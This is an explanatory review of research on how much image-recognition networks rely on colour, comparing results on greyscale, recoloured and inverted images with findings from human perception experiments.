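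A large loss of accuracy on grey medical images does not prove that the diagnosis requires colour. Rodrigues and colleagues trained one network on black-and-white tissue images and another on colour ones, and the first did almost as well as the second. There is little other evidence on tissue images. Haisch, Liesche-Starnecker and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found only one study that systematically compared full colour with reduced colour in tissue images.

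### Which classes lose the most?

An average over a thousand classes can hide large differences between them. Alsallakh and colleagues converted the ImageNet validation images to grey and compared GoogLeNet's results for groups of classes. The table shows some of the changes they report.

| Group or class | Change in grey |
|---|---|
| Dishes | −67% |
| Fruits | −60% |
| Vegetables | −43% |
| Tennis balls | −58% |
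| Jack-o'-lanterns | −48% |
| Lipsticks | −42% |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3% |
| Structures | −3% |
| Measuring instruments | −1% |
| Electronic equipment | 0% |
| Seats | 0% |

The figures for groups do not count confusing two kinds of fruit as an error, so the grey food images must have caused mistakes across groups. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the network often mistook food for tableware, cookware, containers, fungi or fish. A plate of food may still look like a plate in grey, which could explain some of these mistakes.

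Alsallakh and colleagues looked at the training images to find out why the losses differed between groups. Most groups of manufactured objects came in many colours, so the network had to learn features that did not depend on colour. The exceptions, such as tennis balls and lipsticks, had training images of a particular colour, as the lifeboats did. This links the losses to the training images' colours more directly than Singh and colleagues' results do, although Alsallakh and colleagues judged the variety of colours by eye.

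Burgert and colleagues made a similar comparison for each of the thousand classes with a ResNet-50. The network relied more on local shape than on colour for 94.2% of the classes, and more on texture than on colour for 77.6%. Colour mattered at least as much as texture for the remaining classes, which number more than 200.

Surprisingly, the classes singled out for strong colour reliance include sunglasses, swimsuits, ladles, coffeepots, chains and gongs, but no fruit or vegetables. Gongs are often bronze, but sunglasses and coffeepots come in many colours.

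Overlapping labels may explain some of these cases. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that two ImageNet classes, "sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses", contain the same kind of object. A network has little basis for choosing between them, so a small change to the image could change its answer. If it gets 20 of a class's 50 validation images right in colour and 10 in grey, its relative accuracy is about 0.5, even if it still recognises every pair of sunglasses as sunglasses. Burgert and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it is a reason to check which wrong answers a network gives before concluding that a class depends on colour.

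### Scenes and segmentation

Greyscale results for photographs of whole scenes seem scarce. Haisch and colleagues describe experiments by Buhrmester and others, who trained networks in colour and tested them in grey on several datasets. The error rate rose by about 8% on CIFAR-10. It rose more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of tiny photographs, and on FlickrScene, a set of landscape photographs. Accuracy fell most for classes defined largely by colour. The networks told people from the background almost as well in grey as in colour.

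These results fit the idea that colour matters more for scenes such as coasts and forests than for objects with a distinctive outline. People seem to depend on colour less than models do. According to the literature review in *One Channel to Rule Them All* (2026), a lack of colour has little effect on how people categorise scenes at first glance.

Researchers have also applied the test to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If two regions of 100 pixels share 50 pixels, they cover 150 pixels and the score is 33%.

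*Pixel-level Semantics Guided Image Colorization* (2018) reports that a segmentation network trained on everyday photographs scored 86% on colour images and 79% on grey versions. Adding plausible but artificial colours to the grey images with the paper's own colouring program raised the score to 81%. The added colours may have helped the network identify objects, or they may have made the images look more like its training images.

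The loss can be far greater when colour nearly defines the label. *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation* (2022) tested two networks, FCN and U-Net, that find human skin in photographs. On grey images, FCN scored 47% and U-Net scored 0.6%, finding almost no skin. After training that included images with altered colours, their scores on grey images rose to 77% and 69%. The grey images therefore contained enough information to find most of the skin, but the networks had not originally learned to use it.

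The difference between FCN and U-Net also suggests that results from one network are not enough to judge a dataset, although the networks Singh and colleagues compared had similar patterns of accuracy loss.

*Just Drive* (2021) reports that the DeepLabV3 network's segmentation score on street scenes fell by an average of 41.8%. That average covers several ways of altering colour, so it does not show how much the score would fall if the images were only turned grey.

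### Robots that follow instructions

Some of the largest recent losses come from robot control. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to choose a robot's movements, on three sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Turning the camera images grey reduced the baseline model's success rate to nearly zero on all three sets.

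Another model was trained on images that had been randomly altered to help it cope with different lighting. On one set of tasks, it succeeded 89.8% of the time in colour and 90.5% in grey. The tasks therefore did not require colour, although the baseline model had come to depend on it. A robot must make a long series of correct movements to complete a task, which may be why the baseline's success rate fell almost to zero, while image classifiers usually lose only part of their accuracy.

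The researchers do not regard the second model as a success. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* points out that standard benchmarks seldom require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so a model can ignore colour and still score well. Such a model would struggle if told to pick up a red cup when a blue cup of the same shape is beside it. A relative accuracy near 1 on grey images can therefore mean either that a model recognises objects well without colour or that it has stopped using colour even where the task needs it.

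## What happens when colours are wrong rather than missing?

A grey image has no chroma, so a model has to rely on other cues, whereas incongruent colours can point it to the wrong answer. For example, a lemon turned grey could be a lemon or a lime, but one turned green looks like a lime.

In the fire-engine example, the colour rule scored 90% on the original images and 50% in grey. If we turn every red vehicle blue and every other vehicle red, the rule classifies only 10 fire engines and 10 vans correctly, so its accuracy falls to 10%, far below chance. Its relative accuracy, corrected for chance, is (10 − 50) / (90 − 50) = −1. The shape rule still scores 85%.

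### Objects in the wrong colours

Psychologists compared normal, grey and wrong colours long before anyone did so with neural networks. In one experiment by Tanaka and Presnell, 30 students saw the name of an object for 1.5 seconds, then a picture, and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether they matched. Each object appeared in normal colours, in grey and in wrong colours, such as a blue banana.

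Objects with a typical colour might have less distinctive shapes, which would make any extra cue more useful. To rule this out, Tanaka and Presnell first timed 24 other students as they recognised objects in grey pictures. They then chose 12 objects without a strong typical colour, including a saw and a chair, that took about as long to recognise in grey as 12 colour-diagnostic objects. The table shows the average response times in the main experiment.

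| Colour diagnosticity | Normal colours | Grey | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 612 ms | 667 ms | 718 ms |
| Low | 630 ms | 635 ms | 662 ms |

Removing the colour from colour-diagnostic objects slowed people by 55 milliseconds, and making it wrong slowed them by another 51. The differences for the other objects were not statistically reliable. People still recognised nearly everything, with error rates of 2% in normal colours, 3% in grey and 5% in wrong colours.

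Some of the delay may come from reading the name first, since someone who has just read "banana" probably expects yellow. Tanaka and Presnell also asked 36 students to name pictures aloud without reading a name just beforehand. These students named colour-diagnostic objects faster in colour than in grey, so the benefit of normal colours does not depend on having just read the name. But this experiment did not include wrong colours.

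### Scenes in the wrong colours

In *Color Influences Fast Scene Categorization*, Oliva and Schyns (1996) ran a similar experiment with 120 photographs of scenes. Colour was diagnostic for half of them (beaches, forests and valleys) but not for the rest (cities, roads and rooms). Twenty students saw each photograph in normal colours, in grey and in wrong colours, for 120 milliseconds each time, and named the type of scene aloud.

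Oliva and Schyns changed the colours of their scenes without changing the luminance. They used a colour format called L\*a\*b\*, in which L\* is lightness, a\* runs from green to red and b\* runs from blue to yellow. Exchanging a\* and b\* turns a yellow banana red, and reversing their values turns it blue. The researchers made three wrongly coloured versions of each scene this way and used the one that three judges found least typical.

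Students took an average of 786 milliseconds to name natural scenes in normal colours and 816 milliseconds in grey. Wrong colours slowed them by 46 milliseconds compared with normal colours, to about 832 milliseconds. They named cities, roads and rooms almost as quickly in grey (742 milliseconds) as in normal colours (738 milliseconds), and wrong colours caused no comparable delay.

Twenty other students then saw the same images for only 30 milliseconds. They again named natural scenes more slowly in wrong colours than in normal colours, by 36 milliseconds, but no more slowly than in grey. Oliva and Schyns suggest that such a short exposure may not leave enough time for a wrong colour to interfere.

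Oliva and Schyns (2000), in *Diagnostic colors mediate scene recognition*, concluded that people recognise a scene at a glance partly from coarse blobs of colour, which combine with lightness to give the layout. Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic colours contribute to the early stages of scene categorization*, found that people were fastest and most accurate with normal colours, followed by grey, then wrong colours.

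### Channel swap and hue rotation

Researchers usually test networks on wrong colours by swapping channels or rotating the hue. One common swap moves the green value into the red channel, the blue value into the green channel and the red value into the blue channel. This changes a red strawberry pixel with RGB values (200, 50, 20) to (50, 20, 200), which is blue.

A hue rotation first converts the pixel to a hue, a saturation and a brightness value. The hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. For a pixel whose largest value is red and whose smallest is blue, the formula is

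hue = 60° × (G − B) / (R − B)

This gives 60° × 30 / 180 = 10° for the strawberry pixel. A rotation of 180° moves the hue to 190°, between green and blue. The largest and smallest values are still 200 and 20, but blue is now the largest and red the smallest. Green is 200 − 180 × 10/60 = 170, so the pixel becomes (20, 170, 200), a light blue.

| | Red, green, blue | Luminance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (200, 50, 20) | 91 |
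| Channel swap | (50, 20, 200) | 49 |
| Hue rotation by 180° | (20, 170, 200) | 129 |

Hue rotation and this channel swap both change luminance. The brightness value in a hue rotation is the largest of the three channels, which doesn't account for green looking lighter than blue. Oliva and Schyns avoided changing luminance by varying a\* and b\* while keeping L\* fixed. A hue rotation of 240° gives the same result as the channel swap for every pixel.

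The change in luminance can alter the visible outlines in an image. For example, a leaf pixel of (60, 120, 40) has a luminance of 93, almost the same as the strawberry's 91. After the channel swap, the leaf has a luminance of 66 and the strawberry 49, so the lightness contrast at the edge between them increases. Contrast at other edges can decrease. A fall in accuracy after a channel swap may therefore come partly from changes in lightness.

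Grey pixels do not change under either method, because their red, green and blue values are equal. Swapping only red and green also leaves pure yellow (255, 255, 0) unchanged, so that swap would be a poor test of whether a network relies on yellow to recognise lemons.

### Six datasets with swapped channels

Singh and colleagues adapted the psychologists' comparison for neural networks in 2020. They trained networks on ordinary colour images and tested them on the original test images, grey copies and copies with swapped colour channels. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained from scratch on each of six datasets.

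| Dataset | Classes | Original | Grey | Channels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 200 | 40.9% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| Oxford Flowers (flower species) | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
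| CUB (bird species) | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |

Most of the Tiny ImageNet rows in the paper's appendix have the label "STL-10", but this is evidently a misprint.

On every dataset, the network did best on the original images, worse on grey images and worst on images with swapped channels. The order was the same in the human experiments, but the network's losses were far larger. On the flowers, swapping the channels reduced its accuracy from 92% to about 10%.

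Singh and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell least on the two datasets with the fewest classes, STL-10 and Oxford Pets. They suggest studying whether the number of classes affects colour reliance. Class count cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 and Oxford Flowers have almost the same number of classes, yet with swapped channels the network kept 39% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 11% on Oxford Flowers. Another possible cause, which Singh and colleagues also leave for later work, is colour diagnosticity, or how well colour identifies a class. Colour probably helps more in separating flower species than in separating many of the classes in CIFAR-100.

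Singh and colleagues also tested BagNet-9, a network that cannot recognise an object's overall shape because it sees an image only as patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ignores how they fit together. BagNet-9 showed the same order of results, with smaller losses in grey on STL-10 and Oxford Pets than on the other datasets. MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, which can use the overall shape, also did best in the original colours and worst with swapped channels. From these results, they conclude that colour reliance depends more on the dataset than on the network's design.

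### Why are wrong colours worse than grey?

One explanation is that a network treats the wrong colour as evidence for another class, as the colour rule does with a blue fire engine. But a network may also do badly on an image because it looks unlike the training images. To measure this difference, Singh and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often each red, green and blue value occurred before and after each change. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for grey images, from 0.07 to 0.15 for swapped channels and from 0.27 to 0.34 for inverted images.

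Singh and colleagues chose the channel swap over inversion partly because it changes the distributions less, but they acknowledge that even this smaller change could explain why networks do better in grey than with swapped channels. Their accuracy figures cannot separate this from the effect of misleading colour. Examining the wrong answers would help, because a network that follows colour should often mistake a green lemon for a lime rather than for an unrelated object.

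### Training can reduce the loss

Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in three other ways. Each time, they started with a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the new dataset. The first version had no other changes. The second added colour augmentation, which randomly changes the hue, saturation, contrast and brightness of the training images. They trained the third on images with both colour augmentation and randomly swapped channels, then on ordinary images. The table shows accuracy on the test images with swapped channels.

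| Dataset | From scratch | Pre-training only | With colour augmentation | With channel swaps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 52.5% | 73.5% | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| Oxford Pets | 31.8% | 61.6% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.9% | 31.5% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.5% | 22.0% | 28.3% | 32.1% |
| Oxford Flowers | 9.7% | 56.3% | 76.4% | 96.2% |
| CUB | 6.0% | 17.6% | 34.1% | 69.9% |

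Pre-training improved accuracy on the original images too, so part of the gain comes from having a better network. But relative accuracy also rose on every dataset, including from 0.11 to 0.58 on the flowers. Colour augmentation then improved the results with swapped channels, while lowering accuracy on the original images by no more than 2.3 points.

Including channel swaps in training raised accuracy further, but the networks still depended on colour. On all six datasets, they scored higher on images with swapped channels than on grey images. On the bird images, for example, the network scored 71.5% on the originals, 69.9% with swapped channels and 45.4% in grey.

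A channel swap rearranges the colour information without destroying any of it. Two bird species that differ in colour still differ after the swap, so a network can learn to tell them apart in both sets of colours. Good results on swapped images can therefore mean that a network has learned to handle swapped colours, not that it has stopped using colour. Greyscale conversion can remove the colour difference, so a greyscale test can distinguish these two possibilities.

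### School buses and minivans

Wrong colours, like missing ones, affect some classes much more than others. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding the parts of an image that a network's answer depends on. One version searches for the smallest part of the image whose deletion changes the answer. It can delete red, green and blue separately at every pixel, so the result can show which colours the network used.

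Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of ImageNet photographs and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. The VGG16 network kept 83.3% of its correct answers for minivans but only 8.3% for school buses. It lost at least 75% of its correct answers in each of 80 ImageNet classes.

The contrast makes sense because minivans come in many colours, while American school buses are nearly always yellow. Swapping the channels turns a red minivan blue, which is a normal colour for a minivan. The same change gives a school bus a colour that the network has probably rarely seen on one.

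The 3% loss for wheeled vehicles in Alsallakh and colleagues' grayscale test does not contradict this, because that test used a different network and its figure excludes confusion between kinds of vehicle, such as a school bus and a minibus. Wagner and colleagues' percentages differ slightly from relative accuracy because they cover only the images that the network got right at first, and so leave out any that it gets right only after the swap.

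Each class has only 50 validation images, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between 83.3% and 8.3% is too large to be due to chance.

### Hue rotation in 2026

*The Shape of Events* compares nine networks on ImageNet images in the original colours, in grey and with rotated hues. All nine have the ResNet-34 design, so the comparison shows the effect of training. Five of them learned from the outputs of another network, called a teacher, with or without the correct labels. The teachers had learned from colour images, grey images, pure black-and-white images or recordings by an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness.

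The hue test used ten rotation angles, from 0° to 324° in steps of 36°. The published averages include 0°, which leaves the image unchanged. The last column below gives the average for the other nine angles, where the paper reports a figure.

| Training | Original | Grey | Rotated hues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Labels and colour teacher | 74.7% | 63.0% | – |
| Labels and grey teacher | 74.6% | 69.5% | – |
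| Labels and black-and-white teacher | 64.8% | 56.2% | – |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Training with random noise | 74.4% | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| Training with added stylised images | 72.2% | 62.5% | 61.2% |

The ordinary network lost 13.4 points of accuracy with rotated hues, only about 2 more than in grey. In Singh and colleagues' tests of networks trained from scratch, that gap was 4 to 16 points. But the two tests are not equally severe, because the average for rotated hues includes small rotations, such as one of 36° that turns red into orange, and the ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply only at certain angles. ImageNet also has far more training images than any of Singh and colleagues' six datasets.

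Of the six networks with figures for all three conditions, five were most accurate with original colours, less accurate in grey and least accurate with wrong colours. The exception was the network that learned from labels and an event-camera teacher, which did about equally well in grey and with rotated hues. *The Shape of Events* reports one training run per network, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

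The same network was 4.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one on the original images, but 4.4 points more accurate with rotated hues. When the researchers trained both networks for longer and with more varied images, the ordinary network improved from 60.5% to 64.0% with rotated hues, and the other network's lead shrank to 1.8 points.

The network with the largest losses had been trained adversarially, on images altered to fool it. It lost 16.5 points on grey images and 17.1 on images with rotated hues. *The Shape of Events* suggests that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine texture and may make it rely more on colour.

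The results for the network trained with added stylised images also show that favouring shape does not remove a network's reliance on colour. These images combine the content of ordinary photographs with the textures of paintings, which makes texture a poor guide to the label. When shape and texture conflicted, this network classified by shape about twice as often as the ordinary one, but it performed only slightly better on images with rotated hues.

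All nine models are convolutional networks that choose from a fixed list of labels, so the results may not apply to vision-language models, which researchers now also test with recoloured images.

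## What does inverting an image test?

Inverting an image turns it into a photographic negative. Researchers have used negatives to test whether networks recognise objects by their shape, because an object keeps its outline when its colours change. But inversion also makes light areas dark and dark areas light, which can greatly reduce accuracy even on greyscale images.

### What inversion does to a pixel

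If pixel values range from 0 to 1, inversion replaces every value x with

x\* = 1 − x

For example, the red pixel (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.9), a light blue. Its luminance rises from about 0.40 to about 0.60:

- original: 0.299 × 0.9 + 0.587 × 0.2 + 0.114 × 0.1 = 0.398
- negative: 0.299 × 0.1 + 0.587 × 0.8 + 0.114 × 0.9 = 0.602

The two luminances add up to 1 because the three weights do, so a pixel with luminance Y always has luminance 1 − Y in the negative. The hue moves from 7.5° to 187.5°, the opposite point on the colour circle, and every pixel that has a hue shifts by the same 180°.

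Like inversion, a hue rotation of 180° gives every pixel its opposite hue, but it keeps the pixel's largest and smallest RGB values. It turns the dark red (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) into a dark blue-green, (0.1, 0.4, 0.4), whereas inversion turns it into a very light blue-green, (0.6, 0.9, 0.9). The difference is clearest for black and white pixels, which inversion swaps and a hue rotation leaves unchanged.

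Inverting an image leaves its edges in place. If two neighbouring pixels have red values of 0.9 and 0.2, the step between them is 0.7. In the negative the values are 0.1 and 0.8, so the step is the same size but runs from dark to light instead of light to dark. An outline drawing made from the negative would look the same as one made from the original.

### Digits, traffic signs and small photographs

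Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained small networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives. They used MNIST (handwritten digits in shades of grey), CIFAR-10, and a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They also made a grey copy of the traffic signs and trained a separate network on it.

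The last column of the table gives relative accuracy corrected for chance, calculated from their results. Chance is 10% for the digits and CIFAR-10. For the traffic signs it is 3.8%, the average score the researchers measured for random guessing.

| Images | Original | Negative | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2% | 34.7% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, network with 5 layers | 78.2% | 38.6% | 0.42 |
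| CIFAR-10, network with 9 layers | 84.0% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| Traffic signs in colour | 98.5% | 12.7% | 0.09 |
| Traffic signs in grey | 98.1% | 12.3% | 0.09 |

The networks with the best standard accuracy did worst on negatives. On the traffic signs, accuracy fell from over 98% to about 12%. On CIFAR-10, the deeper network still beat chance on negatives, but by only about half as much as on the original images.

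Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training images. CIFAR-10 has birds of many colours, for example, so a network has to learn features that do not depend on one colour. Traffic signs of one kind look much alike, so a network can recognise them without learning to ignore colour or shade.

When the researchers used ordinary data augmentation, adding shifted and mirrored digits to the training images, accuracy on the negatives fell from 34.7% to 12.4%, while accuracy on the original test digits stayed at about 99%. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. Longer training also tended to lower accuracy on negatives but not on ordinary images.

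### Colour cannot explain the failure

The grey traffic signs are the most informative case for colour reliance. The network was trained and tested on images without colour, so inversion could only reverse light and dark. Accuracy still fell by 86 points, as much as it did for the signs in colour. Accuracy on the digits, which are also grey, fell by 65 points.

A large drop in accuracy on negative images is therefore not evidence that a network relies on colour. In a test of only the coloured signs, the fall from 98.5% to 12.7% might have looked like extreme reliance on colour.

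But the near-identical results for coloured and grey signs do not prove that hue was unimportant to the network trained in colour. Reversing light and dark alone brought the grey network close to chance. If that reversal lowered the colour network's accuracy by a similar amount, the wrong hues could have reduced it only slightly further. The 36-point loss on CIFAR-10 is even harder to interpret, because the researchers did not test a grey version of that dataset. The loss could come from luminance, hue or both.

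### Does the failure show a lack of understanding?

Hosseini and colleagues argue more broadly that a negative keeps the meaning of an image, so a network that fails on it has not learned the "semantics" of its training images, that is, what the objects are.

They support this with a test of ten people, who sorted original and negative traffic signs into the 43 classes. Accuracy fell from 98.5% on the originals to 97.3% on the negatives for coloured signs, and from 98.0% to 96.4% for grey ones. Nobody had told the participants that some signs would be negatives.

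However, the participants had a sheet with an ordinary picture of each kind of sign, so they could match the negative to a sign by its outline or symbol. Hosseini and colleagues describe this strategy, noting that only one kind of sign is an octagon and only one is a diamond. The networks had no pictures to compare at test time. People have also read dark letters on light paper and light letters on dark screens for years, while the networks had seen each kind of sign only in its normal shades.

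A network may also fail on inverted images because they are unfamiliar, even if it has learned a good deal about the objects. By Singh and colleagues' measure, inversion changes the distribution of pixel values far more than a channel swap does, and photographic negatives are rare in ordinary use.

Whether a negative is unnatural depends on the task, though. MNIST digits are white on black, so their negatives are black on white, like most handwriting on paper. A digit reader that fails on them has a practical defect, whether or not the failure shows a lack of understanding. Failing on negatives might never matter for a network that sorts holiday photographs.

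Inversion can also change the correct label. Hosseini and colleagues chose datasets with clearly different classes and warn that inverted images might not keep their labels in datasets with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet. For example, a black bear looks white in a negative, and ImageNet has separate classes for black bears and polar bears.

### Learning to recognise negatives

A follow-up study shows that standard accuracy reveals little about performance on negatives. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained the same small network in three ways. The first version used only ordinary images, and the second added correctly labelled negatives. For the third, they shifted the label of every negative up by one class, so the negative of a 3 was labelled "4".

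| Training | Digits | Negative digits | CIFAR-10 | Negative CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| With negatives | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| With wrongly labelled negatives | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

All three networks were equally accurate on ordinary digits, but their accuracy on negative digits ranged from 0% to 99.5%. A benchmark with only ordinary digits could not distinguish them.

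The network trained on wrong labels could still recognise shapes. It gave negative digits the label it had learned for them 99.5% of the time, which requires recognising both the digit and that the image is a negative. It scored 0% on the correct labels because the researchers had trained it to give the wrong ones.

The researchers then tested whether learning to recognise negatives of some classes helped a network recognise negatives of another. They trained a network on ordinary images of all ten classes and negatives of only nine, then tested it on negatives of the tenth. They repeated this for each class. For the digits, average accuracy on the left-out negatives was 97.7%, compared with 28.3% for a network trained without any negatives. For CIFAR-10, it was 75.8%, compared with 38.7%.

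These figures slightly overstate how well the network generalises, because the researchers tested the missing class on negatives of training images, and the network had already learned from the ordinary versions. Even so, it had never seen a negative of that class during training.

The improvement depended on batch normalisation, a common component that keeps the average and spread of a network's internal values similar from one batch of training images to the next. Without it, training on negatives of nine classes lowered accuracy on negatives of the tenth, from 12.2% to 0% on the digits and from 21.4% to 15.6% on CIFAR-10. The network may have learned that a negative always belongs to one of the nine classes, because every negative in its training did.

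A network can even learn to recognise negatives in one dataset from negatives in another. When Hosseini and colleagues added the letters A to J, in ordinary and negative form, to a training set of ordinary digits, the network recognised 99.8% of the negative digits. But it needed many examples. With 10 to 100 negative letters, accuracy on the negative digits was 0%, lower than with none, and with 10,000 it reached about 99%. Adding images of random noise and their negatives did not help.

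These results weaken the claim that networks fail on negatives because they cannot learn shapes. A network of the same design could recognise negatives of a class it had seen only in ordinary images, once it had been trained on other examples in which exchanging light and dark did not change the label. The 2017 networks had no such examples. The results still support Hosseini and colleagues' more limited point that high standard accuracy does not guarantee that a network has learned to ignore this exchange.

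### A network built to ignore the direction of an edge

*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) traces part of the problem to a network's first layer. A unit in this layer multiplies the red, green and blue values in a small patch by learned weights and adds the results, so it responds to an edge between particular colours in a particular direction rather than to edges in general.

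A unit that takes two adjacent pixels as input might have a weight of +1 for the left one and −1 for the right. If the pixel values are 0.9 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.7. In the negative, the values are 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum is −0.7. Many networks replace negative sums with zero before the next layer, so this unit would respond strongly to the original edge but not at all to the same edge in the negative.

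Le and Kayal designed a unit that avoids this. For each colour channel c, it subtracts the patch's average value, applies the same pattern of weights w, and takes the absolute value:

output = Σ α_c · |w · (p_c − mean of p_c)| + b

Here p_c is the patch in that channel, α_c is a positive number that sets how much the channel counts, and b is a constant. Inversion reverses the sign of every difference from the average, and the absolute value removes that sign. In the two-pixel example, the absolute value turns −0.7 into 0.7, so the unit responds with 0.7 to both versions.

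They replaced the first layer with such units in a version of VGG for CIFAR-10 and a version of ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. They also trained networks with random colour shifts, which change the hue and saturation of an image. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Dataset and network | Original | Negative | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
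| CIFAR-10, edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with colour shifts | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, both changes | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, trained with colour shifts | 48.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, both changes | 42.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

Edge units reduced the relative loss on negatives from 60.5% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.9% to 3.7% on Tiny ImageNet. They also lowered accuracy on the original images, by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet.

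The network's first layer is designed to give almost the same output for an image and its negative, so the small loss on negatives does not mean that the network has learned more about objects. Le and Kayal confirmed this on CIFAR-10, where inversion changed the output of the edge units by about one part in ten million. The formula predicts no change, but on Tiny ImageNet they measured a change of about 30%. This was still less than half the change they measured in the second layer of an ordinary network.

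A network that handles negatives well can still depend on colour. On Tiny ImageNet, the network with edge units lost 3.7% of its accuracy on negatives but 23.9% on colour-shifted images. The network trained with colour shifts lost 59.6% of its accuracy on negatives and 3.9% on colour-shifted images. Which network appears much less sensitive to changed colours therefore depends on whether a researcher tests them with negatives or colour shifts.

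### Why people find negative faces difficult

Faces are well known to be hard to recognise in negatives, so the results from the ten people in the traffic-sign experiment don't show that negatives are easy for people in general. Sormaz, Andrews and Young (2013), in *Contrast Negation and the Importance of the Eye Region for Holistic Representations*, showed people negatives of grey photographs of 32 famous faces. People recognised 43.8% of the faces in the negatives, counting only those that the same person could later identify in an ordinary grey photograph.

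The researchers also restored one strip of each negative to its normal shades. Restoring the eyes raised recognition to 75.7%. Restoring the forehead, nose or mouth gave between 49% and 57%, which was not significantly better than recognition of the full negative. Only eight people saw each version, but the advantage of restoring the eyes was large and held when the researchers analysed the results face by face.

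One explanation for the difficulty is shading. *Depth Structure from Asymmetric Shading Supports Face Discrimination* explains that people tend to assume light comes from above, so a surface that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom seems to bulge outwards. A surface with the opposite shading looks hollow. Inversion reverses the shading, which makes the rounded parts of a face harder to interpret.

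Another explanation is that a negative changes pigmentation, the natural lightness and colour of skin, hair and lips, which people use to recognise faces. Pale skin becomes dark and dark hair becomes light. Sormaz and colleagues cite research in which people were poor at recognising faces that had normal three-dimensional shape but no pigmentation.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the effect of the eyes, because when only the eyes have their normal shades, most of the face still has reversed shading and pigmentation. Gilad, Meng and Sinha proposed in 2009 that people instead rely on the eyes being darker than the skin around them. This contrast holds in almost any light, so it could be a reliable starting point for recognising a face.

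Negatives also affect the simpler task of recognising that something is a face. *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* recorded people's brain activity as images gradually gained contrast. It detected a response to ordinary faces at 5.1% of full contrast and to negatives at 10.8%. The response reached its full level at 22.6% for ordinary faces but not until 69% for negatives.

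According to Sormaz and colleagues, negatives seem to disrupt the recognition of faces more than that of other objects. But the difference is one of degree. *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal* (Vuong, Peissig and colleagues, 2005) compared faces with Greebles, a family of invented objects, and found that reversing light and dark could make both harder to recognise, particularly when their surfaces had pigmentation.

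The results for faces are a strong reason not to treat failure on negatives as a lack of understanding. Participants in Sormaz and colleagues' experiment could identify the famous people in ordinary photographs but failed on more than half of the negatives, because inversion had disturbed the visual cues they used. A network can fail for the same kind of reason.

### Separating luminance from hue

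An experiment can separate the two effects of inversion by testing the same images in four versions. One is the original, one has only its luminance reversed, one has only its hue reversed, and one has both reversed, which is the ordinary negative. For a pixel with luminance Y, the following formulas apply to each of its three values x:

| | Normal hue | Opposite hue |
|---|---|---|
| Normal luminance | x | 2Y − x |
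| Reversed luminance | x + 1 − 2Y | 1 − x |

A brown pixel, (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), has a luminance of about 0.45. Reversing only the luminance gives about (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), a lighter brown. Reversing only the hue gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.6), a greyish blue as light as the original. Reversing both gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.7), a lighter blue.

Reversing only the hue can give strongly coloured pixels values that a screen cannot display. The red pixel (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), for example, would need a red value of 2 × 0.398 − 0.9, or about −0.1. The program has to replace this with 0, which slightly changes the luminance that was supposed to stay fixed. Researchers should report how many pixels this affects.

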